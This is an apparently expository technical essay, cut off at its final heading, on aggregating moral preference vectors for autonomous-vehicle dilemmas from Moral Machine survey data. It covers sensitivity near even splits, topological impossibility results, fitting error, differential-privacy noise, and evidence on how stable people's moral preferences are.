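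The bigger problem for stability is that outcomes swing sharply when the groups are nearly equal in size. At 170°, a group that grows from 45% to 55% of the population goes from winning 21% of disputed pairs to 79%. Near an even split, each one-point change in a group's share of the population changes the winner in about 2 tan(φ/2)/φ percent of disputed pairs, with φ in radians. That is 1.3% at 90° and 7.7% at 170°. In a town of 1,000 voters split 505 to 495 at 170°, ten people changing sides would reverse nearly 8% of the disputed choices.

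However, each pair can reverse only once as a group grows. The average turns steadily towards that group's vector, so once a choice matches the group's preference, further growth never changes it back.

Feffer and colleagues don't claim that real groups are uniform. In general, a group's pull on the average is its share of the population multiplied by the length of its mean vector, and internal disagreement shortens that vector. If the 70% majority is so divided that its mean vector has length 0.5, a united 30% minority has as much pull as a 46% group in the original model. At 170°, that minority wins 26% of disputed pairs instead of 4%. A choice can therefore change because a group has become more united, even if nobody has joined or left.

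### When the average is close to zero

The swing is so sharp because vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel when averaged. Two equal groups 170° apart have an average of length 0.09. If they were exactly opposite, the average would be zero and every option would score zero. The software would have no basis for a choice, and a single extra voter could decide every dilemma.

An average that is merely close to zero is almost as unreliable, and two surveys of the same population could produce nearly opposite vectors.

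A short average also produces small margins, so the vehicle's choice between options has little effect on total utility. But the groups' own margins may be large and nearly cancel when added. A new survey could reverse most of a fleet's choices without any real change in opinion, and about half the population would strongly object to either set of choices.

### Why no rule avoids the jump

A developer might look for a better way to combine many directions into one without sudden jumps. In *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, Chichilnisky (1980) traced this kind of difficulty to the shape of the space that preferences form. Her theorem, applied to directions, shows that with at least two features and two voters, no method can meet all three of the conditions that *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* (1994) calls continuity, anonymity and respect of unanimity. Continuity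 means that small changes in the voters' directions produce only small changes in the result. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on which voter holds which preference. Respect of unanimity means that if all voters share a direction, the result is that direction.

With two features, the possible directions form a circle, and the proof for two voters is short:

1. Start both voters in the same direction. Hold the second voter still and turn the first through a full circle. The result moves without jumps and ends where it began, so it has gone round a whole number of times, k, which may be zero or negative.
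2. By anonymity, turning the second voter while the first stays still also takes the result round k times. Turning one voter and then the other therefore takes it round 2k times.
3. Now turn both voters together. By unanimity the result turns with them and goes round exactly once.
4. The movement in step 2 can change gradually into the one in step 3 if the second voter starts turning earlier and earlier. A whole number cannot change gradually, so 2k must equal 1, which is impossible.

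With N voters the argument gives Nk = 1, which is also impossible. With three or more features the directions form a sphere, and a more advanced version of the argument applies.

The direction of the average satisfies anonymity and unanimity, so it must jump somewhere, and it jumps where the vectors cancel out. Another rule could move the jump but could not remove it without violating anonymity or unanimity. For example, a rule that always copies one particular voter never jumps, but it ignores everyone else. A direction fixed by law also never jumps, but it stays the same even if all voters want a different one.

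If the vectors keep their lengths, their mean is continuous, treats voters equally and respects unanimity, because vectors of every length fill a space without a hole. But the vehicle's choices depend only on direction, so the jump returns when the software uses the mean to choose.

A more useful solution is to limit how much the voters can disagree. A space is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a single point without leaving itself, as an arc can but a full circle cannot. *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (1986) shows that certain contractible spaces of preferences have suitable rules. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, proves that a connected space equivalent in shape to one built from finitely many simple pieces has suitable rules only if it is contractible. *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* identifies three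 contractible families of preferences that economists study, including smooth preferences with a single best point.

Voters in a vehicle survey may agree enough to keep the average preference vector from becoming too short, which limits how far one voter can rotate it. Suppose the features only count the victims of 20 character types, and no voter gives any type a positive weight. Any two voters' vectors are then at most 90° apart, so they cannot cancel out. If each vector has length 1, its weights add up to −1 or less, and so do the average's weights. The shortest vector that meets this condition spreads the total evenly over all 20 weights, so the average has a length of at least 1/√20, or about 0.22. In an electorate of 1,000, replacing one voter would rotate the average by less than half a degree, however much people disagreed about whose death was worse.

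There is less protection in real surveys because people may reasonably give either positive or negative weight to features such as being a passenger or crossing legally, and a vector fitted to 14 answers may contain wrong signs.

Another exception has little practical use because it requires infinitely many voters, and every survey has a finite number of participants. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) constructs continuous rules without a dictator for this case, but these rules are limits of dictatorial ones.

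### How far apart are real populations?

How much the jump matters depends on whether real groups hold nearly opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. For each country, they estimated nine effects, such as how much more often people spared the young than the elderly. Worldwide, that difference was 49 percentage points. They put the nine effects on a common scale and used a clustering algorithm to group similar countries.

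Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, has weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster, which consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence, has stronger preferences for sparing the young, women, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The same clusters appeared when they used only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions, so language probably does not explain the clusters.

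These differences are mostly of degree. In the country plots in Awad and colleagues' supplement, the age effect ranges from roughly 40 to 60 percentage points and the social status effect from roughly 20 to 50. Nearly every country favours sparing women, by up to about 30 points. Demographic groups differ even less. Awad and colleagues split the 492,921 people who completed a demographic survey by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and no split produced two groups that favoured opposite sides on any of the nine effects.

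On this evidence, countries and demographic groups are like Feffer and colleagues' two groups when the angle between them is small. Each group's influence is then close to proportional to its size, and the groups' average is well away from zero.

But group averages can hide opposed factions inside every country. For instance, the worldwide preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers is weak, perhaps because most people hardly care, or perhaps because two large factions cancel out. The average effect would look the same either way, but the vehicle's choices would be fragile only in the second case. To find out which is true, researchers would have to cluster individual voters instead of countries.

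### Adding or reweighting a country

Countries can agree about the sign of every weight and still disagree about trade-offs. Suppose a vehicle must kill either one child or two elderly people, and consider two invented countries. In country A, the average weights are −0.9 per child and −0.4 per elderly person, so killing the child scores −0.9, killing the elderly people scores −0.8, and the vehicle spares the child by a margin of 0.1. In country B, the weights are −0.6 and −0.5, so the scores are −0.6 and −1.0, and the vehicle spares the elderly people by 0.4. The two weight vectors are only 16° apart, but the θ/π formula still gives disagreement on about one pair in eleven.

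Suppose country A has 400,000 participants and favors sparing the child by an average margin of 0.1, for a total lead of 40,000. Country B, which has an average margin of 0.4 the other way, reverses the choice if it joins with more than 100,000 participants. If each country counts equally instead, B reverses the choice with any number of participants, because the average margin becomes (0.1 − 0.4)/2 = −0.15.

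The supplement by Awad and colleagues describes three ways to weight countries and an objection to each:

| Weighting | Effect | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| By number of participants | Countries with many visitors to the site dominate | Visitors may not be the population that matters |
| Equally | Every country has the same influence | Luxembourg counts as much as China |
| By population | China and India have far more influence | Some people would object to so much weight for populous countries |

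The choice greatly affects countries with small samples. The largest national sample in the cluster analysis has 448,125 people and the smallest has 101, so changing from the first method to the second multiplies the smaller country's influence, relative to the larger one's, by more than 4,000. Awad and colleagues consider all three methods justifiable but open to criticism. When every country's average picks the same option in a dilemma, the consistency property ensures that all three methods pick it too, so the choice of method matters only when the countries' averages disagree.

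Developers could partly predict how adding a new country would change the average. Across 72 countries, cultural distance from the United States correlated at 0.49 with distance from the United States in Moral Machine preferences. People in individualistic countries more strongly preferred saving more lives, while people in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. People in poorer countries and in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally.

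### An unrepresentative sample

Moral Machine visitors are not representative of their countries' populations. Most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. If a developer changes a group's share from w to w′, the average changes by (w′ − w) times the difference between that group's mean vector and everyone else's. About 70% of visitors were men, according to the supplement, so giving men and women equal weight would move the average by about a fifth of the difference between women's and men's mean vectors.

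Awad and colleagues made a fuller correction for the United States. They divided respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and weighted each cell to match its share in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Twenty cells had no Moral Machine respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the government survey's sample. After the reweighting, the five strongest effects kept their order and changed only slightly. The preference between pedestrians and passengers, one of the weakest effects, changed more.

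This suggests that choices based on strong preferences would stay the same with a better sample. But the correction works only if people who visited the site resemble people in the same cell who did not. Someone who seeks out a website about driverless cars may think differently from a neighbour of the same age and income, and reweighting by demographics cannot correct for that. Awad and colleagues also tested only one country and, as in their other checks, only the overall effects.

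*Life and death decisions* reports a replication that used a different sample and tested one feature at a time. When participants had to favour one side, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide effects, providing independent support for them. But requiring people to favour a side may distort their answers. In *How morally egalitarian are we?*, Fleischfresser reports on research suggesting that people are more egalitarian than the Moral Machine's results imply.

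In a choice between one man and one woman, someone who values both equally has a margin of zero. Adding such people to the electorate shrinks the average margin but cannot change its sign. The vehicle would therefore keep sparing the woman even if most of the population did not want it to consider gender.

National differences may also depend on the question. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, studied nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences about how an autonomous vehicle should distribute risk in ordinary traffic. Participants weighed the probability and severity of accidents as the vehicle adjusted its position in its lane. Adding another country to such a survey would probably change the average less than adding one to a survey about whom a vehicle should kill.

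## How much noise in individual vectors survives averaging?

The calculations so far treat each voter's preference vector as known. In practice, an algorithm estimates it from a few answers, and the estimate usually has a noticeable error. The effect on the average depends on whether the voters' errors point in different directions or in the same one.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

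We can write voter i's estimated vector as βᵢ + b + eᵢ, where βᵢ is the voter's true vector, b is an error that all voters share, and eᵢ is an error specific to this voter, independent of everyone else's and zero on average. The mean of N estimates is β̄ + b + ē, where β̄ is the mean of the true vectors and ē is the mean of the specific errors. Variances of independent errors add, so if each specific error has variance σ² in a given weight, their sum has variance Nσ² and their mean has variance σ²/N, which gives ē a typical size of σ/√N in that weight. The shared error b stays the same size however many people take part.

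Suppose x leads y by an average margin of 0.02, and the estimate of each voter's margin is typically off by 1. With 1,000 voters, the random error in the average margin is about 0.03, and the wrong option comes out ahead 26% of the time. With 10,000 voters this happens 2% of the time, and with the Moral Machine's 1.3 million the error shrinks to 0.0009 and a mistake is practically impossible. But if every estimate is also biased by 0.03 towards y, the vehicle picks y, and adding voters makes that wrong choice more certain.

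Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors to the site may be poorly informed or answer hastily, but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out. This is right for errors that differ from person to person. Good survey design can also turn some shared errors into random ones. For example, none of the 23 features records whether the car swerves, so if staying on course always killed the passengers, a general reluctance to swerve would look like indifference to passengers. Because the site randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, this reluctance counts against each group equally often and only adds noise.

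Randomisation does not help when the form of the question causes the error. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities that can conflict, such as saving the most people and protecting their own family. Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. For instance, someone may not want vehicles to place a disproportionate share of all deaths on one group, so the right choice in one dilemma depends on the choices in others. Flanigan and Si prove that answers about single dilemmas contain no information about the strongest priorities of this kind, so averaging the vectors of even a million voters who held such a priority would not recover it.

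People who cannot settle a conflict between their priorities must still click on one of the two pictures. Their errors average out if they click at random, but not if most of them fall back on the same habit, such as sparing the larger group. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved conflicts in ways that did not match the learning algorithm's assumptions, and found that accuracy fell greatly by some measures and modestly by others. The algorithm needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they were undecided.

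### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

The fitting step causes its own errors. A vector β fits an answer if β·(x − z) is positive, where x is the option the voter chose and z the one they rejected. Requiring β·(x − z) = 1 for all 14 answers gives 14 equations in 23 unknowns, which have a solution whenever none of the 14 differences x − z is a linear combination of the others. Some vector then fits all 14 answers, even if the voter chose by tossing a coin.

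The method breaks when a voter's weights fit all her answers perfectly. Suppose Ana, from the earlier three-voter example, has given two answers. She would rather the car kill two pedestrians than three passengers, and one passenger than two pedestrians. Her weights of (−0.4, −0.4) fit each answer with a margin of 0.4, so the model gives the pair a probability of Φ(0.4)² = 43%. Doubling the weights raises this to Φ(0.8)² = 62%, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 99.99%. Because lengthening the vector always raises the probability, no vector makes her answers most probable, and an algorithm that searches for one keeps lengthening hers until something stops it.

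Wang and colleagues point out this problem in the founding paper, which describes plain maximum-likelihood fitting with no cap. For many of the 1.3 million voters, the length of the fitted vector must therefore depend on when the software stopped searching. A long vector indicates clear preferences only for people who answered many more questions than there are weights. The arbitrary lengths can change decisions. If the search stops when Ana's weights are ten times too large, her margin for swerving is 4 instead of 0.4. This outweighs Carla's margin of 1.9 for staying on course, so the vehicle swerves.

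More answers would not determine all 23 weights either, because one feature, the total number of victims, is the sum of the 20 character counts. Adding 1 to the weight of every character type and subtracting 1 from the weight of the total leaves every score unchanged. This redundancy does not affect any choice, but it makes the length of a vector even less meaningful.

#### A cap on length

Wang and colleagues introduced the norm bound B for privacy, but it also solves this problem. The algorithm now searches only among vectors whose absolute weights add up to at most B. If some vector fits all of a voter's answers, the search ends at that limit. Most single-session voters then get vectors of the same length, so nobody gains influence because the software ran for longer.

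However, the cap introduces a shared error that can reverse a decision, as a small example shows. Suppose there is a single feature, and each voter answers three questions in which the options differ by one unit. A voter with a true weight of 0.5 gives the expected answer 69% of the time. If all three answers agree, which happens in 36% of cases, the fitted weight reaches the cap, assumed here to be 2 or −2. If they split two to one, the fitted weight is 0.43 or −0.43. The average fitted weight is therefore 0.71 for this voter, and 1.89 for a voter with a true weight of 2. So the fit exaggerates weak preferences and slightly understates strong ones.

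If 75% of the voters favour x with a weight of 0.5 and the other 25% favour y with a weight of 2, the true average favours y by 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the average of the fitted weights favours x by 0.75 × 0.71 − 0.25 × 1.89 = 0.06. Collecting more answers from each voter would correct this error, but adding more voters would not.

#### A shared prior

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) use other people's answers to help estimate each voter's weights. They assume that the weights of everyone in a group, such as a country, come from one normal distribution, and they estimate its mean and spread together with the individual vectors. Very long vectors are improbable under this distribution, so the estimated weights no longer grow without limit. When a voter's own answers provide little information, the estimate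 stays close to the group's mean. The model also estimates how the weights correlate. If people who strongly favour sparing infants usually favour sparing pregnant women too, an answer about infants helps to estimate both weights.

They also reduced the number of weights by replacing the character types with 18 abstract features, such as being old or female. To test the model, they sampled Moral Machine respondents in groups of 4 to 128, fitted it to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as the groups grew. Additional respondents did not help when they fitted each person separately, because one person's answers then did not affect another's vector. The shared prior also predicted better than a single vector for the whole group, so individual differences were detectable even in eight answers.

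Noothigattu and colleagues cite a shared prior as a remedy for their own sparse data. But it makes the formula for one voter's effect on the average inexact, because each new voter changes the group's distribution and therefore slightly changes everyone else's estimated vector. A single normal distribution also describes a population of two opposed factions poorly, because it places the centre between them, where there are no voters.

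### How many answers are enough?

Nobody knows the true vectors of Moral Machine visitors, so Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters. They gave each voter a true vector, generated answers from the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and fitted a second vector to the answers. Then they applied the Borda count to the rankings from the true vectors and to those from the fitted vectors, and counted how often the same option won both times.

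| Voters | Features | Options | Same winner after 30 answers each | After 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of voters reduced the mismatches from 15.7% to 10.7% after 30 answers and from 7.6% to 5.1% after 100. Both rates fell by a factor of about 1.5, close to the √2 ≈ 1.4 expected if the errors were independent. With so few voters, random error was apparently the main cause of mismatches. The experiment did not test the thousands of voters at which shared error would begin to dominate.

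The number of answers per weight matters just as much. With 20 voters and five options, the match rises from 75% at 1.5 answers per weight to 84% at three, 88% at five and 92% at ten. Moral Machine voters gave about 0.6 answers per weight. Averaging over so many voters makes up for the resulting random error, but not for any error that the fitting step makes in the same direction for everyone.

The simulation also favors the method, because its voters behave exactly as the model assumes. They choose the lower-scoring option in only about 6% of comparisons. The simulation tests fitting without averaging. Noothigattu and colleagues tested averaging separately, using the true vectors. With five options, the averaged vector's choice matched the Borda winner up to 93.9% of the time. They did not report a simulation that combined both sources of error.

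The mean can be estimated without accurate individual vectors. Ge and colleagues proved that one comparison per voter can be enough, and a simple procedure makes this plausible. Suppose every voter's vector has length 1, and each voter answers one question whose difference z between the two options points in a random direction. We record z if the voter prefers the first option and −z if they prefer the second. The recorded vector's component along the voter's own vector is positive more often than not, while its components at right angles are as likely to be positive as negative. The records therefore average out to a fixed multiple of the mean vector, which is sufficient because it has the right direction and only direction affects choices.

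You can learn almost nothing about a voter from one answer, but this procedure introduces no error shared across voters, so adding voters makes the estimate more accurate. The procedure would not work on the existing Moral Machine data, because the site's dilemmas cover only a limited set of directions.

### When the software predicts votes instead

A system that has more time to decide than a car in an emergency can keep each voter's model, use it to predict how that voter would rank the options, and hold a simulated election. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules give the right result when some predictions are wrong. They were building such a system for a food charity, to decide which organisation should receive each donation. Each voter made about 100 comparisons between options described by seven features, and the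 fitted models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

Kahng and colleagues assume that each voter's predicted ranking is a random distortion of the true one, and that larger distortions are less likely. Under the Mallows model, which they use, a ranking that reverses k pairs of options has a probability proportional to φᵏ, where φ is between 0 and 1. The prediction therefore reverses two neighbouring options with probability φ/(1 + φ).

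The Borda count provably withstands errors in predicted votes. If the true average Borda scores of two options differ by more than a certain amount, the chance that the predicted votes put them in the wrong order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required gap depends on how accurate the predictions are but not on the number of voters. In simulations with 100 voters who broadly agreed about 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes for values of φ up to 0.3, at which predictions reverse 23% of neighbouring pairs.

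Rules that follow head-to-head majorities can fail even when the true majorities are large. These include Copeland's method, which counts how many other options each option beats. Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank a first and b second, while the other 45 rank b first and a last among many options, so that a truly beats b by 55 to 45. If predictions reverse neighbouring options 20% of the time, they wrongly rank b above a for 11 of the 55. They almost never reverse options that are far apart, so the other 45 are still predicted to prefer b. The predicted vote therefore goes to b by 56 to 44, and adding more voters makes this result more certain.

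The individual errors in this example are independent, but they do not cancel, because a headcount ignores how strongly each voter prefers one option. Misreading a supporter of a can only lower a's total, and a's supporters are easier to misread because they prefer a to b only slightly. When software averages margins, an error can raise or lower a voter's margin, so the errors offset each other. The capped weights in the earlier example lose part of this advantage because three unanimous answers lead to a weight of 2 whether the voter's preference is weak or strong, which brings the average close to a headcount.

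Kahng and colleagues' negative result applies to the worst case. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compares five voting rules on simulated elections with ten candidates and 100 voters. Copeland's method and the Borda count produced the most robust winners.

Nearly all reasonable voting rules agree once a single vector represents everyone, so the choice of rule hardly matters for Noothigattu and colleagues' vehicle. Any error in that vector can still affect the vehicle's decisions.

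### Noise added on purpose

Some noise is deliberately added to preference averages to protect privacy. Without it, anyone who knows the average and all but one of the individual vectors can calculate the missing one. Wang and colleagues consider moral preferences sensitive enough to need differential privacy, which limits one person's influence to a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε lowers this limit and gives more privacy.

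The added noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at r is proportional to e^(−|r|/λ), where the scale λ is the average size of the noise. Replacing one voter changes the weights of the average by at most 2B/N in total. This changes the probability density of any noisy result by a factor of at most e^(2B/(Nλ)). Setting λ = 2B/(Nε) makes this bound e^ε.

Wang and colleagues propose three algorithms. The table uses their cap of B = 2 and their sample of 200 Moral Machine voters, with ε = 1:

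| Where the noise goes | Who sees a voter's true vector | What it protects | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the average | The organiser | All of a voter's answers | 0.02 per weight |
| Into each voter's vector | Only the voter | All of a voter's answers | 4 per weight |
| Into each voter's fitting objective | Only the voter | Any single answer | About 22 per coefficient |

Adding noise to each vector means that voters need not trust the organiser, but it greatly reduces accuracy. Averaging 200 vectors partly cancels the independent noise, reducing its typical size from 4 to 4/√200 = 0.28. This is √200, or about 14, times the 0.02 that a trusted organiser would need to add. It is also more than three times the average size of the 23 weights, which is less than 0.09 because their absolute values add up to at most 2. With as many voters as the full Moral Machine dataset, the noise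 in the average would be only 0.0035, so voters in a very large survey could keep their vectors secret and still get a usable average.

Letting voters choose their own level of privacy, which the second and third algorithms allow, is riskier. A voter who chooses ε = 0.01 adds noise with a scale of 400 to each weight of their vector. In a group of 200, this voter's noise shifts every weight of the average by about 2, which is as large as the sum of the absolute values of all the true weights. The norm bound does not prevent this because it applies before the noise is added.

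The third algorithm approximates each voter's log-likelihood by a quadratic function, adds noise to its coefficients, then looks for the vector that maximises the noisy function. It protects one answer at a time, a weaker guarantee that should allow better accuracy. On the 200 Moral Machine voters, it reached the same levels as adding noise to the average, with over 80% of the baseline accuracy for ε above 0.3 and over 90% for ε above 1. Adding noise to each vector gave the worst results.

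The third algorithm's good results are hard to explain. With 23 features and ε = 1, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the noise in each coefficient a scale of about 22, but a voter's 13 answers can contribute at most about 10 to any coefficient that involves a single weight. Someone should replicate the result before a developer relies on it.

The baseline is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues state that the original method without privacy is 98.2% accurate on the 200 Moral Machine voters and 92.4% accurate on a simulated group of 50. Both numbers also appear in the founding paper, but there 98.2% is how often the average of all 1.3 million vectors agreed with the Borda count on two options, and 92.4% is the learning result for 20 simulated voters. Wang and colleagues almost certainly copied both figures instead of measuring them on their own samples. The effect on the percentages is small,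 since 90% of 98.2% is 88.4%. But the comparison does not show how much accuracy the average of these 200 voters lost to the noise.

#### Noise in the answers

Another option is to add noise to the answers before fitting a vector to them. In randomised response, a voter's device reverses each answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. Protecting all 13 answers together at ε = 1 would leave only 1/13 of the privacy budget for each, so the device would have to reverse each one with 48% probability.

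Even independent reversals make every voter look less decisive, so they produce a shared error if the fitting step ignores them. At a reversal rate of 27%, a true weight of 2 is estimated as 0.58 and a true weight of 0.5 as 0.22, so strong preferences shrink the most. The organiser knows the reversal rate, so the fitting step can correct the shared error, but the random error remains.

Research on training language models from human preferences has found a similar trade-off. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) trained a model on privatised preference labels. The model learned better when privacy was weaker, but the private method still did worse than a standard method that used the original labels. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes between protecting only a person's preference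 and also protecting the question and the proposed responses. A question put to a language model may itself be private, but the Moral Machine's software generates its dilemmas, so protecting the answers is enough.

### What does privacy guarantee about the choice?

Differential privacy covers anything computed from the noisy average, including the vehicle's choices. Suppose that, before the organiser draws the noise, the vehicle has a 70% chance of staying on course in some dilemma. At ε = 1, the guarantee allows one person's answers to change this to anything between 26% and 89%. At ε = 0.1, the range is 67% to 73%, but the noise is ten times larger. The guarantee is also weaker for groups. Ten people acting together at ε = 0.1 can have as much effect as one person at ε = 1.

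The guarantee does not imply that the vehicle makes the choice the voters' true average would make, since random choices that ignore the voters would be perfectly private. A vehicle that always follows the exact average cannot be private at all. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a broad class of voting rules without randomness. Such a rule picks x when everyone prefers x and y when everyone prefers y. If the voters switch from x to y one at a time, the choice must reverse at some point, and there a single person changes the probability of x from 1 to 0.

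A randomised rule can spread this change over many voters. With n voters, the probability of choosing x has to fall from 1 to 0 in n steps, so at least one step must be 1/n or more. Sakaue and colleagues construct a randomised rule that comes close to this limit and has a better worst-case guarantee on the quality of its choices than any deterministic rule, but they have no efficient way to compute it.

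*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a lead must be to survive the noise, measuring the lead by the number of voters who would have to change their preferences to alter the result. If a trusted organiser adds the noise, the required lead depends on the privacy parameter ε and the number of options, but not on the number of voters. With two options and ε = 1, a lead of 13 voters is enough for the paper's method to announce the true winner 99% of the time. If each voter adds their own noise, the required lead grows in proportion to √n/ε, where n is the number of voters. It can be far larger for rules with several rounds, such as the single transferable vote, because each voter may have to report information about many possible rounds.

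The same contrast appears in preference averaging. Wang and colleagues add noise to the average. For a choice between one man and one woman, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 when N = 200, B = 2 and ε = 1. Replacing one voter can change the margin between the two options by up to 0.02, so the noise is equivalent to about two replacements, regardless of the number of voters. If noise is added to each vector instead, the noise that remains after averaging is equivalent to 28 replacements among 200 voters and about 2,300 among 1.3 million.

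Hillebrand and colleagues' method outputs one winner, so a fleet that relied on it would use more of its privacy budget on every new dilemma. Releasing a noisy vector uses the budget only once, because the vehicles can apply the vector to any number of dilemmas without revealing anything more about the voters. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (2025) covers an intermediate case, in which the organiser publishes a full consensus ranking of a fixed list of options.

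All vehicles with the same noisy vector make the same choice in the same dilemma, even when the choice is close. But if the developer publishes a new average every year, each release needs fresh noise, which will reverse some close choices even if every voter's answers stay the same.

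## Do people's preferences hold still long enough to be averaged?

A second survey of the same voters would produce a different average even without added noise, because people do not always answer a moral question the same way twice. The most detailed evidence comes from studies of kidney transplants, in which researchers repeatedly asked people to choose between two patients described by their features. Preference averaging uses the same kind of comparison.

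### The same question again

Participants in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* attended ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and only the order of presentation varied. On controversial questions they changed their answers 10–18% of the time on average, with a spread of 14–15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever changed and others changed often. Changes were more common on questions that people found difficult or took longer to answer. The participant pools were small, with fewer than 50 people.

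Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and all five took just over eight days. In each session, participants made 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, years of life gained, number of child dependents and past violent crimes.

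Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reshuffled so that people would not recognise them. In two of the six, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other patient. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Keswani and colleagues measured each person's response instability on each comparison, which is the share of answers that differed from the one that person usually gave. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest when seven features favoured the same patient.

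Two answers from the same person differ more often than these percentages suggest. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability p each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 11% when p is 6% and 32% when p is 20%.

People can contradict their own choices this often within minutes. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reran eight published political science surveys in which people chose between two profiles, such as election candidates. Respondents who saw an identical choice moments later picked the same option only about 75% of the time. The subject matter is different, but a disagreement rate of roughly 25% suggests that much of the instability in the kidney study could be momentary too.

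The kidney data could help settle this, because each repeated comparison appeared twice within a session. But the instability score pools all the repeats, so it does not distinguish a change within 20 minutes from a change between Monday and Friday. Someone who gives one answer five times and then the other five times gets the same score as someone who alternates between them.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, partly because people were less stable on comparisons that were difficult for them. This argument is weak because they measure difficulty by how close the two patients' scores are under the person's own fitted weights, and random error reverses close choices most often. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a voter with a margin of 1.55 gives the less usual answer 6% of the time, and a voter with a margin of 0.84 does so 20% of the time, though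 neither voter's preferences change. Preference averaging therefore already assumes instability of this size.

### Do the weights change too?

Lapses on single questions could leave a person's underlying weights intact, so Keswani and colleagues also measured whether the weights moved. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected the agreement for chance:

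(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two models score 0.7 if they agree on 85% of pairs when chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Low scores indicate what Keswani and colleagues call model instability.

Sixty answers do not determine eight weights exactly, so the models from two sessions would differ somewhat even if the person's preferences had not changed. That error should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, so the decline in agreement as the gap grew is better evidence of real change. But the rank correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explains little of the variation in agreement.

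Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted models | People | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, then fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, then fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most of all, throughout |

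The median split labels about half the participants unstable, however steady everyone is. The two measures also share 12 of each session's 60 answers, and careless answering would raise both.

In the first two groups, people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the weights, which is zero if a person uses a single feature and highest if all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups, though the correlations were modest (−0.23 and −0.19).

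The last group's fitted weights moved a lot, but it is unclear whether they moved in a consistent direction. This group seems to show the most dramatic change because session number has a correlation of 0.74 with model shift, a running total of squared changes from one session to the next. That total can only go up, even if a person's weights keep fluctuating around the same point.

### What the prediction errors show

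Unstable participants were also harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. The difference was 5 points with a single language model, GPT-2, trained on half of everyone's pooled answers.

Part of this gap is unavoidable. If a person randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, no model can predict their answers with less than 20% error, even if it has their weights exactly right. A high error rate therefore does not show that the learned weights are wrong.

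The pooled model did 3 points worse on people who were stable on both measures than on the two mixed groups, so its errors did not simply rise with instability. Keswani and colleagues think this is because the model learned from the whole population and predicts individuals poorly in general. It made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups. A pooled model would have trouble predicting someone with firm but unusual priorities, even though a personal model could do so easily.

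None of this tests whether the population's average shifted. The pooled model's errors show how well one set of common patterns fits individuals, and they could rise or stay the same whether or not the average shifted.

Keswani and colleagues also tested the effect of time by training each personal network on one session and checking it against later ones. In the group that was unstable on both measures, errors rose significantly but slowly with time for three of the four training sessions. For networks trained on the first session, their regression implies an increase of less than one percentage point each time the question number doubles. The gap of about ten points between this group and the most stable one was there from the start. Over a week or so, inconsistency from one answer to the next seems to matter more than gradual change.

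### What each kind of change does to the average

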